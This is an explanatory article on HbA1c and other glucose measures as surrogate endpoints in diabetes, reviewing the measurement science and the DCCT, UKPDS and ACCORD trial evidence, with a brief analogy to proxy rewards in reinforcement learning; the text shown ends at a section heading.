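# HbA1c and Other Blood-Sugar Measures as Stand-Ins for Patient Outcomes

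## What is HbA1c, and what is it supposed to stand for?

HbA1c, often written A1C in American documents, is the percentage of a person's haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, that has glucose attached to it. It reflects average blood glucose over the previous two to three months. Doctors use it to diagnose diabetes and to decide whether treatment is working, and companies usually win approval for glucose-lowering drugs by showing that the drugs reduce it. People can't feel their HbA1c. Those with diabetes take treatment to live longer, to keep their sight and their kidneys, and to avoid heart attacks and strokes, so lowering HbA1c matters to them only as far as it brings about those outcomes.

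### Diabetes and its harms

Insulin is a hormone that the beta cells of the pancreas release when blood glucose rises. It lets muscle and fat take up glucose and reduces the amount the liver makes. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the beta cells, and the patient needs injected insulin to survive. In type 2 diabetes, which is far more common, the body responds weakly to insulin and the beta cells gradually lose the ability to compensate. Treatment of type 2 usually starts with diet and tablets and may eventually include insulin. The two types can be hard to tell apart in practice, and doctors misdiagnose up to 40% of adults with new type 1 diabetes, according to the American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025).

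The association sets the diagnostic threshold at an HbA1c of 6.5%, a fasting glucose of 126 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), or a glucose of 200 mg/dL two hours after a drink containing 75 grams of glucose. These tests identify partly different people, and the two-hour test finds the most cases. Risk rises continuously from below all three thresholds, and more steeply at higher levels.

Very high glucose can kill within days, mainly through diabetic ketoacidosis, in which the blood turns acidic because the body lacks insulin and burns fat. Other complications take years to develop. Microvascular complications affect the small vessels of the eyes, kidneys and nerves, and can end in blindness, dialysis or numb feet. Macrovascular complications affect the large vessels and include heart attack, stroke and blocked arteries in the legs. Glucose plausibly matters so much for microvascular complications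 because cells in the retina, kidney and nerves take in glucose without needing insulin, so their glucose levels rise with the blood's. Heart attacks and strokes have several strong causes besides glucose, including high blood pressure and cholesterol.

Diabetes treatment can cause hypoglycemia, or glucose that is too low, for example when someone takes too much insulin for the food they eat or the exercise they do. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) distinguishes three levels. Level 1 is a reading from 54 to 69 mg/dL; at about 70, a healthy body starts to release adrenaline, which causes shaking, sweating and a racing heart. Level 2 is anything below 54, where the brain begins to run short of fuel. Level 3, or severe hypoglycemia, is any episode, whatever the reading, in which the person is so impaired that someone else has to help. It can lead to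 seizure, coma or death. Insulin and two older classes of tablet, the sulfonylureas and meglitinides, cause nearly all of these episodes. Some people with long-standing diabetes lose the early symptoms, so their first sign of a low is confusion.

### Clinical endpoints, risk markers and surrogates

A trial needs an endpoint, a variable that the investigators define precisely and compare between treatment groups. The terms below come from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary kept jointly by the US drug regulator and the National Institutes of Health. A clinical endpoint, such as death, blindness or an episode of severe low blood sugar, directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. A risk marker ("risk biomarker" or "prognostic biomarker" in the glossary) is a measurement that predicts who is likely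 to fall ill or get worse. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that investigators use in place of a clinical endpoint because they expect a treatment's effect on the surrogate to predict its effect on the clinical endpoint.

HbA1c is a risk marker in the sense that people with different levels have different risks; those at 9%, for example, lose their sight more often than those at 7%. Calling it a surrogate means that if a treatment lowers someone's HbA1c from 9% to 7%, that person's risk falls by a predictable amount. HbA1c can be a risk marker without being a surrogate. A blood transfusion lowers a diabetic patient's HbA1c, because the donor's cells usually carry less glucose, but it does nothing for the patient's eyes. Transfusion isn't a treatment for diabetes, but a drug might also affect HbA1c and the patient's risk through different mechanisms, and data on untreated people could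 not reveal this.

For this reason the glossary grades surrogates by the evidence behind them, from "candidate" through "reasonably likely" to "validated", and ties validation to a specific clinical benefit. A measurement can therefore be a validated surrogate for one outcome and a poor one for another in the same patient. The FDA's draft guidance to drug companies, *Diabetes Mellitus* (2023), treats level 3 hypoglycemia as a clinical endpoint, since the patient has visibly stopped functioning, and level 2 as a surrogate for the effects of low glucose on the brain, such as poor coordination and clouded thinking.

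Trials use surrogates mostly to save time. Eye and kidney disease develop over years, so a trial that waits for them must be large and long. HbA1c changes within three months. The FDA asks companies to measure it after at least 12 weeks of stable dosing and, for most drugs, to make the main comparison at six months. Surrogates can also help when an outcome is rare. Severe low blood sugar is rare enough that the FDA expects a trial measuring only those episodes to need more participants or a longer run, and in some circumstances it accepts a combined count of level 2 and level 3 events instead.

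Reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score, has a similar pair of terms. The proxy reward is the score the program trains on, and the true reward is the score its designers say they care about and use to judge it. The comparison with surrogate and clinical endpoints is close but imperfect, since designers decide what counts as the true reward, while death and blindness matter whether or not anyone chooses them as endpoints.

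### How glucose gets into the measurement

Haemoglobin consists of four protein chains, two alpha and two beta. Glucose enters the red cell and reacts, without an enzyme, with the amino acid valine at the exposed end of a beta chain. The first product, a Schiff base, is unstable and can break down again, but some of it rearranges into a stable form, HbA1c, which lasts as long as the cell lives. The name A1c comes from chromatography, in which chemists separate haemoglobin and label its minor fractions in order. *Glycated Haemoglobin (HbA1C) in Cardiac Surgery* reports that Huisman and Meyering isolated HbA1c in 1958, and that Koenig and colleagues proposed using it to follow diabetes in 1976.

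The amount of glucose attached to a red cell depends on how much glucose surrounded it and how long it has been in circulation. Red cells live about 120 days, and a blood sample contains cells of every age. Nearly all of them have been exposed to yesterday's glucose, but only the few oldest were exposed to glucose from 100 days ago. HbA1c therefore reflects a weighted average of blood glucose in which recent weeks count for more.

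We can estimate the weights with a simple model in which every red blood cell lives exactly 120 days, the bone marrow replaces cells at a constant rate, and glucose attaches at a rate proportional to its concentration. The share of today's cells that were already circulating t days ago is then 1 − t/120. The latest 30 days therefore account for about 44% of the reading, the 30 days before that for 31%, the next 30 for 19%, and the oldest 30 for 6%.

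In the same model, if a treatment abruptly lowers glucose to a new steady level, HbA1c moves about 44% of the way to its new value in a month and about 91% in 12 weeks. This is consistent with the waiting time the FDA asks for.

### From HbA1c to average glucose

Patients who test at home see glucose in mg/dL, and a percentage means little beside those readings. An international study known as ADAG (A1C-Derived Average Glucose) set out to connect the two, and its results appeared as *Translating the A1C assay into estimated average glucose values* (2008). The investigators followed 507 people for three months: 268 with type 1 diabetes, 159 with type 2 and 80 with neither. Four times during that period, each participant had at least two days of continuous glucose monitoring (CGM), in which a sensor under the skin reports glucose every few minutes. On at least three days a week they also pricked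 a finger seven times a day. That came to about 2,700 readings a person. The investigators then fitted a straight line between average glucose and the HbA1c at the end of the three months:

mean glucose (mg/dL) = 28.7 × HbA1c − 46.7

An HbA1c of 7% corresponds to an estimated average glucose of about 154 mg/dL (28.7 × 7 − 46.7). Each additional percentage point adds 28.7 mg/dL, so 8% corresponds to about 183 mg/dL and 9% to about 212.

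The line relating HbA1c to average glucose fits a population better than it fits an individual. HbA1c accounted for 84% of the variation in average glucose among the participants, but the sample ran from healthy volunteers to people with diabetes, and a wide range of values raises the correlation. The American Diabetes Association gives a 95% interval for mean glucose of 123 to 185 mg/dL at an HbA1c of 7% and 147 to 217 mg/dL at 8%, so someone who averages 165 could plausibly get either result. The association also cautions that these figures rest on one study, that 83% of its participants were non-Hispanic White, and that its sensors were an early type that needed calibrating several times a day.

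Estimates of average glucose depend partly on when people test. The NGSP's *HbA1c and Estimated Average Glucose (eAG)*, from the US programme that certifies HbA1c tests, gives an older formula fitted to 1,439 participants in an earlier trial of type 1 diabetes: 35.6 × HbA1c − 77.3. This gives 172 mg/dL at an HbA1c of 7% and 243 mg/dL at 9%, the latter about 31 mg/dL above the newer figure. Those participants took samples before meals, 90 minutes after meals and at bedtime, but not overnight, which probably explains part of the gap.

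### One average, two patients

Even a perfect conversion would give only an average. A patient whose glucose stays at 154 mg/dL day and night has the same mean as one who spends half of each day at 60 and half at 248, since (60 + 248) / 2 = 154. Both will have an HbA1c of about 7%, at the edge of the goal that the association sets for many adults. The first patient is always within the 70 to 180 mg/dL range that CGM users aim for, while the second is always outside it and spends twelve hours a day in level 1 hypoglycemia.

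Real patients don't alternate so neatly, but the problem is common in clinics. *How to Measure Glycemic Variability?* uses the same contrast, between a patient with steady glucose and one whose glucose swings but whose HbA1c is identical, to argue for measuring the spread of glucose as well as its level. *Common Pitfalls in the Interpretation of Endocrine Tests* warns that people who take several insulin injections a day can look well controlled if the doctor reads only HbA1c.

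Glucose attaches to hemoglobin roughly in proportion to its concentration, so an hour at 40 mg/dL and an hour at 268 leave about the same deposit as two hours at 154. The harm does not average out in the same way, because an hour at 40 can cause a seizure that the later hour at 268 does not undo.

HbA1c can therefore improve while the patient gets worse. Suppose someone's blood sugar is steady at 183 mg/dL, which corresponds to an HbA1c of 8%, and they start taking a larger evening dose of insulin. Their blood sugar now drops to 67 for six hours each night and stays at 183 the rest of the day. The mean falls to 154, and a few months later their HbA1c is 7%, an apparent improvement that came entirely from hypoglycemia.

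HbA1c does not reliably show who is having hypoglycemia (low blood sugar). According to the American Diabetes Association (ADA), tight treatment raised the rate of hypoglycemia in randomised trials, but in observational studies people with either low or high HbA1c had more of it than those in the middle. For people whose glucose varies a lot, the ADA recommends reading HbA1c together with finger-prick or continuous glucose monitoring data.

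### What distorts the reading

The arithmetic so far assumes that red cells have a normal lifespan. In the simple model above, HbA1c is proportional to the average age of the cells in the sample, so anything that shortens their lives lowers the reading. Shortening the lifespan from 120 days to 90 would lower an HbA1c of 8% to roughly 6% with no change in glucose. *Low Hemoglobin A1c (HbA1c) Revealing Hemolytic Anemia in a Growth Hormone-Treated Child* describes a child whose doctors were checking HbA1c because growth hormone raises the risk of type 2 diabetes. An abnormally low value led them to discover a disease that was destroying the child's red cells early.

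The main sources of error, drawn from *Common Pitfalls* and the association's two documents, are these:

| Condition | Effect on HbA1c | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Haemolytic anaemia, hereditary spherocytosis | Falsely low | Red cells die before they gather much glucose |
| Bleeding, transfusion | Falsely low | New or donated cells replace older ones |
| Treatment with erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates red-cell production | Falsely low | More young cells in the sample |
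| Anaemia from lack of iron, folate or vitamin B12 | Falsely high | Fewer new cells, so the average cell is older |
| Haemoglobin variants | High or low | Depends on the variant and the laboratory method |
| Sickle cell disease | No valid result | The patient makes no haemoglobin A to measure |

About 11% of Black Americans carry a variant of the gene for the enzyme G6PD that lowers HbA1c. The reduction is about 0.8 percentage points in men with the variant and about 0.7 in women with two copies. A man with the variant whose HbA1c would otherwise be 7.0% would have a reading of 6.2%, and a doctor relying on that test alone would tell him he does not have diabetes.

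In several studies, Black people had an HbA1c about 0.3 percentage points higher than White or Hispanic people, and researchers have not settled why. The American Diabetes Association advises against using race as a stand-in for poorly understood genetic differences, and notes that HbA1c seems to predict complications about equally well in Black and White populations.

When a patient's red blood cells make HbA1c unreliable, doctors can use fructosamine or glycated albumin, which measure glucose attached to proteins in the blood serum. These proteins are replaced faster than red blood cells, so the tests reflect only the past two to four weeks. Far fewer trials have linked these tests to patient outcomes.

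### The haemoglobin glycation index

Two people without any blood disorder can also have the same average glucose but different HbA1c, partly because the lifespan of red cells normally varies. In 2002 the biochemist James Hempe and colleagues proposed a measure of this difference called the haemoglobin glycation index, which is a person's measured HbA1c minus the HbA1c that a regression line predicts from their glucose. A positive index means that the person's haemoglobin carries more glucose than expected from their blood readings. *Effect of biological variation in HbA1c and blood glucose* reports that the index ranges from about −2 to +2 percentage points among people without known diabetes, and that it tends to stay consistent within a person over time.

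The prediction depends on the reference population. Hempe, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Standardizing the haemoglobin glycation index*, fitted their line to 18,675 American adults who had no diagnosis of diabetes and took no treatment for it:

predicted HbA1c = 0.024 × fasting glucose (mg/dL) + 3.1

They counted an index below −0.15 as low and one of 0.15 or more as high. For a fasting glucose of 150 mg/dL, the line predicts an HbA1c of 6.7%, so someone with that glucose and a measured HbA1c of 7.4% has an index of +0.7, which is high. But other researchers use different lines, and the one in *The Association Between the Hemoglobin Glycation Index and Cardiometabolic Diseases* predicts about 7.6% for the same glucose. That makes this person's index −0.2, which is low on the 2021 cut-offs. Hempe and colleagues wanted a standard equation, which would at least make results comparable between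 studies.

A second weakness would remain in how the index is calculated. *High hemoglobin glycation index is associated with increased risk of diabetes* notes that the original index used mean blood glucose, and that later work substituted a single fasting value because it is easier to get. With the fasting value, a person whose glucose is normal on waking but rises sharply after every meal will have a high index even if their red cells are normal.

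It is unclear whether the index carries medical information of its own. Hempe and colleagues link a high index to more hypoglycemia and vascular disease. Part of the link with vascular disease probably arises because the index is calculated from measured HbA1c, so people with a high index tend to have a high HbA1c too. In type 1 diabetes, *CGM‐derived average glucose is more strongly associated with microvascular complications than HbA1c* suggests that the deviation is noise.

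The link with hypoglycemia has a more direct explanation. Suppose two patients both aim for an HbA1c of 7%, but one has an index of +1 relative to mean glucose and the other has an index of −1. When both reach the target, the first has the average glucose that normally goes with 6%, about 126 mg/dL, and the second has the average that normally goes with 8%, about 183 mg/dL. To get the first patient to 7%, the doctor has to lower glucose much closer to the hypoglycemic range than the HbA1c would suggest.

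## What is the evidence that lowering HbA1c helps patients?

People with diabetes who have a high HbA1c go blind, develop kidney failure and die from the disease more often than those whose HbA1c is near normal. The usual figures come from the UK Prospective Diabetes Study (UKPDS), a trial in type 2 diabetes whose investigators also analysed the participants as a single cohort, regardless of treatment group. *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* (Ferreira, 2009) reports that each percentage-point difference in HbA1c was associated with a 21% difference in the risk of any diabetes-related outcome, 14% for heart attack and 37% for microvascular disease.

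The analysis compared people with different HbA1c levels, so it can't show that a one-point fall in HbA1c causes these reductions in risk, although Ferreira and many other writers describe the figures that way. People with different levels differ in other ways too. Someone at 9% has probably had diabetes for longer than someone at 7%, and may also weigh more, have higher blood pressure or miss more doses. Statisticians can adjust only for the differences that the investigators recorded. Treatment also matters, because someone who needs insulin to reach 7% risks hypoglycemia from it, unlike someone who is at 7% without drugs.

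A randomised trial avoids both problems. It assigns the lower glucose target at random, so the groups start out alike, and its results include any harm from the treatment.

### Type 1 diabetes: DCCT and EDIC

The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT) ran from 1983 to 1993 at 29 centres in the United States and Canada. Its 1,441 volunteers were 13 to 39 years old and had type 1 diabetes with no eye or kidney damage, or only early signs of it. NIDDK, the US institute that paid for the trial, describes the two treatments in *Blood Glucose Control Studies for Type 1 Diabetes*. People in the intensive arm took insulin at least three times a day or wore a pump, tested their blood at least four times a day and saw the trial staff every month. People in the standard arm, which the trial's papers call "conventional", took one or two injections a day, tested urine or blood daily and saw the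 staff every three months.

Average HbA1c was about 7% in the intensive arm and 9% in the standard arm. The investigators stopped the trial a year early, after a mean follow-up of 6.5 years, because the results were already clear. *The effect of intensive treatment of diabetes on the development and progression* (1993) gives them:

| Outcome | Risk reduction in the intensive arm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
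| New retinopathy (damage to the retina), in people who had none | 76% | 62 to 85% |
| Worsening of mild retinopathy | 54% | 39 to 66% |
| Severe retinopathy, in people who began with the mild form | 47% | 14 to 67% |
| Microalbuminuria (at least 40 mg of the protein albumin in a day's urine) | 39% | 21 to 52% |
| Albuminuria (at least 300 mg) | 54% | 19 to 74% |
| Clinical neuropathy (nerve damage) | 60% | 38 to 74% |

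These effects are very large, and even the smallest effects within the confidence intervals would mostly be worthwhile. But severe hypoglycemia was two to three times as common. A participant with healthy eyes therefore took on an immediate risk of seizure or coma in exchange for a lower risk of complications years later.

Besides having lower HbA1c, the intensive arm had more clinic visits and more testing than the standard arm, and this extra attention could have protected people's eyes in some other way. To test this, the investigators adjusted the comparison for the HbA1c that participants reached. *Practical steps to improving the management of type 1 diabetes* reports that the difference in HbA1c accounted for more than 90% of the benefit. This is good evidence, but it is weaker than the trial itself because participants were randomly assigned to treatments, not to HbA1c levels.

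The DCCT could not determine whether lowering HbA1c prevents heart disease, because its participants were young and had few heart attacks or strokes. *Glycemia and Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* reports 0.5 events per 100 patient-years in the intensive arm and 0.8 in the standard arm. The relative reduction was 41%, but with so few events the confidence interval ran from a 68% reduction to a 10% increase.

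When the trial ended, its staff taught the standard arm how to use intensive treatment, and all participants returned to their own doctors. Since 1994 the investigators have followed nearly all the survivors in an observational study, Epidemiology of Diabetes Interventions and Complications (EDIC). Within about five years the two former arms had similar HbA1c levels, averaging around 8%, but their outcomes still differed. NIDDK reports that the former intensive arm had 49% less eye surgery 21 years after the trial ended, 33% less advanced kidney disease after 24 years, and 30% less cardiovascular disease after 22 years. Deaths were 33% lower after 21 years. The American College of Physicians (2015) called the same difference in mortality modest. Both descriptions are fair, because few participants died and the absolute difference was therefore small.

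In EDIC's early results, intensive treatment lowered the combined risk of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death by 57%. In the 30-year analysis, *Intensive Diabetes Treatment and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Type 1 Diabetes* (2016), the reduction was 32%, with a confidence interval from a 3% increase to a 56% reduction. Intensive treatment probably lowers cardiovascular risk in type 1 diabetes, but by less than the first reports suggested. In the same analysis, participants' lower HbA1c throughout DCCT and EDIC statistically accounted for all of the treatment's effect on cardiovascular disease.

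### Type 2 diabetes: UKPDS

UKPDS tested the same question in type 2 diabetes. Between 1977 and 1991 it enrolled newly diagnosed patients, who began with three months of diet treatment. *Intensive blood-glucose control with sulphonylureas or insulin compared with conventional treatment* (1998) reported the main comparison, which covered 3,867 patients with a median age of 54. Patients in the intensive arm took a sulfonylurea or insulin, with a target fasting glucose below 6 mmol/L (108 mg/dL). Patients in the standard arm stayed on diet alone, and doctors added drugs only if they had symptoms or a fasting glucose above 15 mmol/L (270 mg/dL). Clinics would no longer leave a patient's glucose that high, so the trial measured the gain over a standard of care that is no longer used.

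Over ten years, median HbA1c was 7.0% in the intensive arm and 7.9% in the standard arm. That gap is less than half the one in the DCCT, and the effects were smaller too. The risk of any diabetes-related endpoint, which included outcomes as different as sudden death and cataract surgery, was 12% lower in the intensive arm (confidence interval 1 to 21%). Most of that came from a 25% reduction in microvascular endpoints (7 to 40%). Deaths from any cause were 6% lower, but the interval ran from a 10% increase to a 20% reduction, so the trial did not show that intensive treatment saved lives. Heart attacks were 16% lower, with a p-value of 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and people still argue about how to interpret that result.

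NHS Scotland's *Intensive sulphonylurea with insulin to achieve fasting plasma glucose* expresses the microvascular result as a number needed to treat. Doctors would have to treat 36 people for ten years to spare one of them a microvascular event. Each year, 1.8% of patients on insulin had a major hypoglycemic episode, compared with 0.7% on conventional treatment. For every 100 people on insulin for ten years, about three avoided a microvascular event, but there were about 11 extra major lows, counting at most one per patient per year. Patients on insulin also gained 4 kg more than patients on diet. These numbers don't settle whether the benefit was worth the harm, because a major low usually passes but lost sight is permanent. Reporting only HbA1c, however, would leave out the harms.

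### The legacy effect

UKPDS ended in September 1997, and its patients returned to ordinary care with no attempt to keep them on their assigned treatments. The difference in HbA1c between the arms disappeared within a year. When the results came out in September 1998, patients and doctors were advised to lower glucose as far as possible, and HbA1c then improved by similar amounts in all the groups. Holman, Paul and colleagues (2008), in *10-Year Follow-up of Intensive Glucose Control in Type 2 Diabetes*, followed the patients for another decade. The 24% reduction in microvascular disease persisted. Heart attacks were now 15% lower (p = 0.01), and deaths from any cause were 13% lower (p = 0.007).

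The legacy effect is a benefit of earlier treatment that persists or grows after HbA1c levels in the trial arms have converged. In type 1 diabetes, researchers often call it "metabolic memory".

Part of the legacy comes only from counting more events. The relative reduction in heart attacks hardly changed, from 16% to 15%, but the number of patients who had had one rose from 573 to 997, which made the effect statistically clearer. The relative reduction in deaths did grow, from 6% to 13%. According to the paper's flow chart, 674 (32%) of the 2,118 people in the sulfonylurea and insulin arm who were alive when the trial closed died in the next ten years, compared with 324 (37%) of the 880 survivors in the standard arm. The two groups probably had much the same HbA1c for nine of those ten years, although the investigators stopped measuring it after the fifth.

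Holman and colleagues offer two explanations. First, high glucose slowly produces damaged proteins called advanced glycation end products, which build up in tissue and take years to clear, so high glucose from a decade ago may still be causing harm. Second, the standard arm's better treatment would take time to begin preventing anything. Soloway (2024), a professor of family medicine, argues that continued differences in treatment might also explain some of the outcomes. At the start of the follow-up, 64% of the former intensive arm took insulin together with tablets, against 46% of the former standard arm, and this difference took five years to disappear. UKPDS also compared tighter with looser blood pressure control and found no legacy effect there, as Diabetes on the Net notes, which is a reason to doubt that long follow-up produces a legacy effect by itself.

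*Post-trial monitoring of a randomised controlled trial of intensive glycaemic control* (2024) gives the latest results. It linked 1,489 of the 1,525 remaining participants to National Health Service records and extended the follow-up to 24 years after the trial. Compared with the standard arm, the sulfonylurea and insulin arm had 10% fewer deaths (confidence interval 2 to 17%), 17% fewer heart attacks and 26% less microvascular disease. The absolute differences were 2.7, 3.3 and 3.5 percentage points. The investigators see no sign that the effect is waning. That is a reasonable reading, but few participants were left to follow, so the extension added only 21% to the person-years in the 2008 analysis.

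The legacy effect strengthens the case that glucose causes complications, since it is hard to explain otherwise why a difference that ended in 1997 should still matter. It also shows a limit of HbA1c, which covers only two or three months, while the damage seems to depend on decades. Two patients who are both at 8% today can face quite different risks if one spent the previous ten years at 7% and the other at 9%.

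### The metformin result

UKPDS also compared 342 overweight patients on metformin with 411 overweight patients on diet. Metformin is a tablet that lowers glucose with little risk of hypoglycemia. Median HbA1c was 7.4% with metformin and 8.0% with diet. This gap was smaller than the one sulfonylureas and insulin achieved, but the clinical effect was much larger. In the metformin group, any diabetes-related endpoint was 32% less common, heart attacks were 39% less common, and deaths from any cause were 36% less common (confidence interval 9 to 55%).

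The observational figures at the start of this section make the oddity easier to see. If one point of HbA1c goes with a 37% difference in microvascular risk, a gap of 0.9 points should bring the risk down to 0.63^0.9, or about 0.66 of its former level, a fall of 34%. The same sum works for the other outcomes:

| UKPDS comparison | Outcome | Reduction predicted from HbA1c | Reduction in the trial |
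|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfonylurea or insulin against diet (gap 0.9 points) | Any diabetes-related endpoint | 19% | 12% |
| | Heart attack | 13% | 16% |
| | Microvascular disease | 34% | 25% |
| Metformin against diet (gap 0.6 points) | Any diabetes-related endpoint | 13% | 32% |
| | Heart attack | 9% | 39% |
| | Microvascular disease | 24% | 29% |

The predictions for sulfonylureas and insulin are about right, given the trial's wide confidence intervals. This agreement is probably the best single argument for HbA1c as a surrogate in type 2 diabetes. The microvascular prediction for metformin is also close, though the trial result was not statistically significant. The heart attack prediction for metformin is too low by a factor of four.

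One explanation is that metformin protects the heart in some way that has little to do with glucose. The review *Metformin* supports this explanation because there were also fewer deaths and strokes with metformin than with the other intensive treatments, even though those lowered glucose too.

The other explanation is chance. The mortality result rests on 50 deaths in the metformin group and 89 in the diet group. The same investigators ran a second, smaller trial, in which 537 patients already taking the maximum dose of a sulfonylurea either added metformin or did not. Diabetes-related deaths were 96% higher among those who added it (confidence interval 2 to 275%). Few doctors believe that metformin nearly doubles the death rate, and an observational analysis of 4,416 UKPDS patients found no increase with the combination. But if chance produced the increase in the second trial, it could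 also have produced the one-third fall in deaths in the first. Pooling the two trials gave a 19% reduction in diabetes-related endpoints (confidence interval 2 to 33%).

The metformin benefit persisted in longer follow-up, with deaths 27% lower ten years after the trial and 20% lower at 24 years. Guidelines made metformin the first-line drug for nearly everyone with type 2 diabetes, including people of normal weight, whom this comparison left out. But the benefit gives little support for using HbA1c as a stand-in for patient outcomes, whether it is real or due to chance. If it is real, most of it did not come from lowering HbA1c. If it is due to chance, so is the most striking evidence that early glucose treatment prevents deaths in type 2 diabetes.

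### Are the microvascular results patient outcomes?

The strongest evidence in both trials concerns small blood vessels, but critics such as Victor Montori, a diabetes specialist at the Mayo Clinic, dispute how much of the benefit patients would notice. They point out that many of the events were steps on a scale for grading photographs of the retina, or protein in the urine. A person can move several steps along the retinal scale and still see well, and can't feel 40 mg of albumin in the urine. Such measurements are themselves surrogates under the FDA-NIH glossary's definition, so the trials partly validated one surrogate against another.

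The UKPDS microvascular endpoint was closer to what patients experience. It counted bleeding inside the eye, kidney failure and laser treatment of the retina. But NHS Scotland notes that the gains were mostly retinal, and the original paper singles out the reduced need for laser treatment. Laser treatment is unpleasant and patients would like to avoid it, but doctors decide when to give it based partly on how the retina looks, and needing it is less serious than going blind.

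Defenders answer that diabetic retinopathy always passes through earlier stages before it causes blindness, and that kidney failure from diabetes usually follows years of protein in the urine. A trial that waited for blindness would have to leave half its participants on the worse treatment until they lost their sight. Defenders can also point to the period before the DCCT, when 31% of patients with type 1 diabetes were blind and 22% had kidney failure, according to ADA Meeting News' *DCCT EDIC proves to be the most impactful research in diabetes history*. The comparison with later patients is weaker evidence than it sounds, because laser surgery and blood pressure drugs spread over the same decades.

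EDIC, the follow-up to the DCCT, is better evidence that lowering HbA1c helps patients. The arm with less progression of retinopathy by 1993 later had half as much eye surgery and a third less advanced kidney disease, which patients do notice. Defenders of HbA1c therefore have the stronger case in type 1 diabetes, where the two arms differed by two points in HbA1c. Critics have a fairly strong case in type 2 diabetes, because the HbA1c gap in UKPDS was smaller, the events were mostly laser treatments, and the absolute difference in microvascular disease was 3.5 percentage points even after the longest follow-up.

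Eye and nerve disease can also worsen before they improve. *Impact of Intensive Glycemic Treatment on Diabetes Complications* (Poonoosamy, Lopes and colleagues, 2023) describes a small group of DCCT participants whose retinopathy worsened soon after intensive treatment began. It also reviews a study of a painful nerve condition that follows a rapid fall in glucose. In that study, Gibbons and Freeman examined the records of 954 patients at one medical centre and found 104 who had developed severe pain or autonomic nerve failure within eight weeks of such a fall. All 104 had lowered their HbA1c by at least two percentage points in three months. Doctors were already evaluating all 954 patients for nerve trouble, so the condition must be much rarer in ordinary practice. But in these 104 people, a steep drop in HbA1c, which would count as a success in a drug trial, came with new nerve damage and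 often eye damage.

The FDA's draft guidance treats a fall in HbA1c as a validated surrogate for lower risk of microvascular complications, citing the DCCT and UKPDS as showing that lowering glucose reduces those complications. A company that shows its drug lowers HbA1c therefore does not have to prove afterwards that the drug protects patients' sight or kidneys. The validation does not extend to heart attacks or deaths. The two trials enrolled young people with type 1 diabetes and people newly diagnosed with type 2, few of whom had heart disease, so they do not cover the older, sicker patients whose HbA1c the ACCORD investigators later tried to bring below 6%.

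## What happened when trials aimed for near-normal blood sugar?

In the 2000s, guidelines advised doctors to aim for near-normal HbA1c in selected patients with type 2 diabetes, although no large trial had tested how that affects heart attacks and deaths. Three trials then did so: ACCORD (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes), ADVANCE (Action in Diabetes and Vascular Disease) and the Veterans Affairs Diabetes Trial (VADT). In all three, doctors kept HbA1c well below the standard group's level for years in the intensive-treatment group. Intensive treatment did not significantly reduce major cardiovascular events in any of the trials, and in ACCORD more people died in the intensive group.

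### How ACCORD lowered HbA1c

Between 2001 and 2005, the ACCORD investigators enrolled 10,251 people at 77 clinics in the United States and Canada. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports the main results. Participants were 62 years old on average, had a median HbA1c of 8.1%, and had lived with diabetes for about ten years. About a third had already had a cardiovascular event such as a heart attack, and the rest were at high risk of one, for example because they smoked and had high blood pressure. The investigators excluded anyone with frequent or recent serious hypoglycemia, so the participants were probably less prone to it than ordinary patients with the same history.

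ACCORD randomly assigned 5,128 people to an intensive arm, with a target HbA1c below 6.0%, and 5,123 to a standard arm, with a target of 7.0 to 7.9%. Doctors could prescribe any glucose-lowering drug on the market, in any combination, so the trial compared two strategies rather than two drugs. Patients in the intensive arm visited the clinic every month for four months and then every two months, with at least one phone call between visits, while patients in the standard arm visited every four months. On average, doctors added a drug, dropped one or changed a dose 4.4 times a year for each patient in the intensive arm and 2.0 times for each patient in the standard arm.

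According to *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, a later reanalysis of the trial, doctors increased treatment in the standard arm when HbA1c reached 8% and reduced it when HbA1c stayed below 7%. A patient who was doing well at 6.8% could therefore end up on less medicine.

Within four months, median HbA1c fell from 8.1% to 6.7% in the intensive arm and 7.5% in the standard arm. After a year it was 6.4% and 7.5%, and it stayed at those levels, which correspond to average glucose of about 137 and 169 mg/dL by the ADAG formula. Three quarters of the intensive arm had an HbA1c of 6.1% or more at one year, so at most about a quarter reached the target of below 6.0%. The trial therefore shows what happens when doctors try hard to get such patients to that target, rather than what happens to people whose HbA1c is that low.

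### Fewer heart attacks, more deaths

The primary outcome was MACE, meaning the first non-fatal heart attack, non-fatal stroke or death from cardiovascular causes. After a mean of 3.5 years the results were these:

| Outcome in ACCORD | Intensive arm | Standard arm | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE (primary outcome) | 352 people (6.9%) | 371 people (7.2%) | 0.90 (0.78 to 1.04) |
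| Non-fatal heart attack | 3.6% | 4.6% | 0.76 (0.62 to 0.92) |
| Non-fatal stroke | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.06 (0.75 to 1.50) |
| Cardiovascular death | 2.6% | 1.8% | 1.35 (1.04 to 1.76) |
| Death from any cause | 257 people (5.0%) | 203 people (4.0%) | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46) |

The primary outcome combines two effects that went in opposite directions, and together they look like a small benefit that chance could explain. For every hundred people in the intensive arm, there was about one fewer non-fatal heart attack and about one more death. MACE counts a non-fatal heart attack and a fatal one as one event each, so the two effects nearly cancel, though few patients would weigh surviving a heart attack and dying equally.

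The intensive arm also had far more hypoglycemia. *Effects of Medical Therapies on Retinopathy Progression in Type 2 Diabetes* (2010) reports that 10.5% of people in the intensive arm had an episode serious enough to need medical help, against 3.5% in the standard arm. For all level 3 episodes, the figures were 16.2% and 5.1%, according to *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*. Mean weight gain at three years was 3.5 kg in the intensive arm and 0.4 kg in the standard arm. Wiki Journal Club's *ACCORD* reports that 27.8% of the intensive arm and 14.1% of the standard arm gained more than 10 kg.

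### Why the intensive arm ended early

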